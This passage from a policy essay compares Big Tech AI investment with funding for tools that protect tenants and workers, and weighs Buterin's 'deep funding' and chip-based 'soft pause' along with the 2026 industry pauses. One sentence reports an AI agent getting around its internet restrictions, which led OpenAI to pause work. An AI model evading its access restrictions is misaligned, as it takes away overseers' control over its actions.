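The figure of 64 also compares what AI can do with what people have adopted. Firms adopt AI slowly too, because they have to reorganise work, connect old systems and decide who is liable for mistakes. US payroll data up to June 2026 showed no mass displacement, despite several years of rapid progress in AI. It is fairer to compare how fast firms adopt AI that replaces people with how fast people adopt tools that protect them.

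Even on that comparison, firms have an advantage. A letting company can decide in one meeting to buy software, while a thousand tenants have to be persuaded one by one and a legislature may take years to act. A firm can also cut hiring in anticipation of technology it hasn't yet installed.

Better general models do help the protective side. A delegate built on a rented model can improve with each release at little cost to its maker, so its abilities may keep pace without special funding. The landlord's agent improves too. But a new model doesn't make courts accept an AI adjudicator's rulings, create a registry through which tenants can find each other, or give people a reason to trust either. Even test sites take time to build. The one for ARIA's *Scaling Trust* programme was planned for the third quarter of 2026 and is now due in early 2027.

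### Forty-seven minutes of spending

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make capital investments of $720–740 billion in 2026. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year earlier. *Scaling Trust*, one of the larger public programmes for AI delegates, has a total budget of £49.8 million (ARIA, 2026), or about $65 million at $1.30 to the pound. At $730 billion a year, the midpoint of their forecast, the four companies would spend that amount in about 47 minutes.

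The comparison exaggerates the imbalance. The companies' data centres also run search engines, business software and the models that delegates would use. Protective tools mostly need engineers, lawyers and organisers rather than new data centres. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, *Scaling Trust* offers teams £100,000 to £3 million for projects of 3 to 18 months. That could pay for a good prototype, but it wouldn't pay to train a leading model or offer a free agent to a whole country.

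Investors may not support the companies' spending indefinitely. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing Financial Times figures, reports that the combined free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later. The four companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after publishing their results. Yet even if they halved their investment, they would spend the equivalent of *Scaling Trust*'s budget in about an hour and a half.

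What matters more is which protective tools will attract private money. A tool needs customers who can pay and a benefit that mostly goes to them, which gives a rough forecast:

| Tool | Who might pay | Will the market build it unaided? |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants that make workers more productive | Employers | Yes, while they still need the workers |
| Shopping and booking agents | Users, sellers, advertisers | Yes, but perhaps not loyal ones |
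| Negotiation software for business | Companies | Yes |
| Mediation for thousands of poor tenants | Unions, charities | Probably not at scale |
| Loyalty tests and open standards | Everyone benefits, so few volunteer | Probably too little |
| Oversight of public institutions | Governments that may not want it | Probably not |

Drago is more hopeful about what he calls countermarkets. A technology that harms people creates demand for something to counter the harm, and he expects people to pay a great deal to stay in the economy. That seems right for a lawyer who still has a salary, but she can't buy much after she loses it. Drago sees this problem and argues for acting now, while ordinary people are still powerful consumers.

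Buterin thinks decentralised tools are particularly hard to fund, since many businesses make money by controlling something. He proposes "deep funding" for projects that benefit everyone. Jurors compare a small random sample of projects, judging for instance which of two contributed more to a result. Competing AI models predict the remaining comparisons, and the system gives most weight to the models that best match the jurors. This would let a few people guide many grants, though someone would still have to provide the money.

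Some private money is already available. The start-up incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme inspired by Buterin's first essay on the subject, according to 80,000 Hours. Start-ups eventually need customers, so this kind of funding suits tools in the upper half of the table better than those in the lower half. Public funders can concentrate on the lower half. ARIA already says it looks for programmes that it considers unlikely to succeed without its help.

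### Slowing the other side

If a protective tool will arrive six months too late, people could either speed it up or slow displacement by six months. Slowing displacement would help every protective tool at once, but it is harder to arrange. Forethought points out that one team can build a useful tool without permission, whereas a company that stops work on a risky one may leave the market to a rival. But one company can also speed up displacement without permission.

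Nielsen thinks people dismiss imperfect restrictions too quickly. Door locks don't stop a determined burglar, but they are still worth having. Opponents of nuclear power probably delayed some kinds of reactor by making them more expensive to develop, even without a ban.

Buterin's first essay said little about slowing AI. The reply he found most compelling was that his plan might work over half a century, but not if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence three years after that. He now suggests starting with legal liability for harm, preferably placed on whoever uses the AI. Users would then want tools that closely follow their intentions, instead of agents that act alone. This might favour AI that complements workers, but replacing a clerk with software is usually legal, and courts can award damages only for harm the law recognises.

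If liability weren't enough, Buterin would build a "soft pause" into industrial AI chips, which would keep running only if three international bodies all signed an approval each week. Withholding approval could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Any one body could do this by refusing to sign, which would give each enormous power. A pause would also be very costly for an economy that depended on AI. Buterin intends it for a looming catastrophe, so it would be unlikely to help workers who were losing influence gradually. He also calls it a stopgap, because a laptop may be able to do in five years what takes a supercomputer today.

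The pauses that AI companies made in 2026 were much smaller. OpenAI said in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Even a two-week halt to all AI progress would have left a trend that doubles every four months only about 8% lower. In September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause more of its work until it had better safeguards. Both pauses were meant to control dangerous agents, not to give workers or voters time to adapt.

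Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* went further by asking companies and governments to coordinate the speed of progress. Altman agreed with the aim. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators, but that alone doesn't slow progress. In September, President Trump said he would never "stifle" AI and signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside audits.

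A slowdown would help people most if it limited the training of new models but left everyone free to use existing ones. Protective tools that work with current models could then spread while the most capable models stopped improving. Employers and landlords could also use that time, and many would have more money to spend on tools of their own. A slowdown would therefore help tenants and workers catch up only if someone paid for their tools and the law allowed their use.
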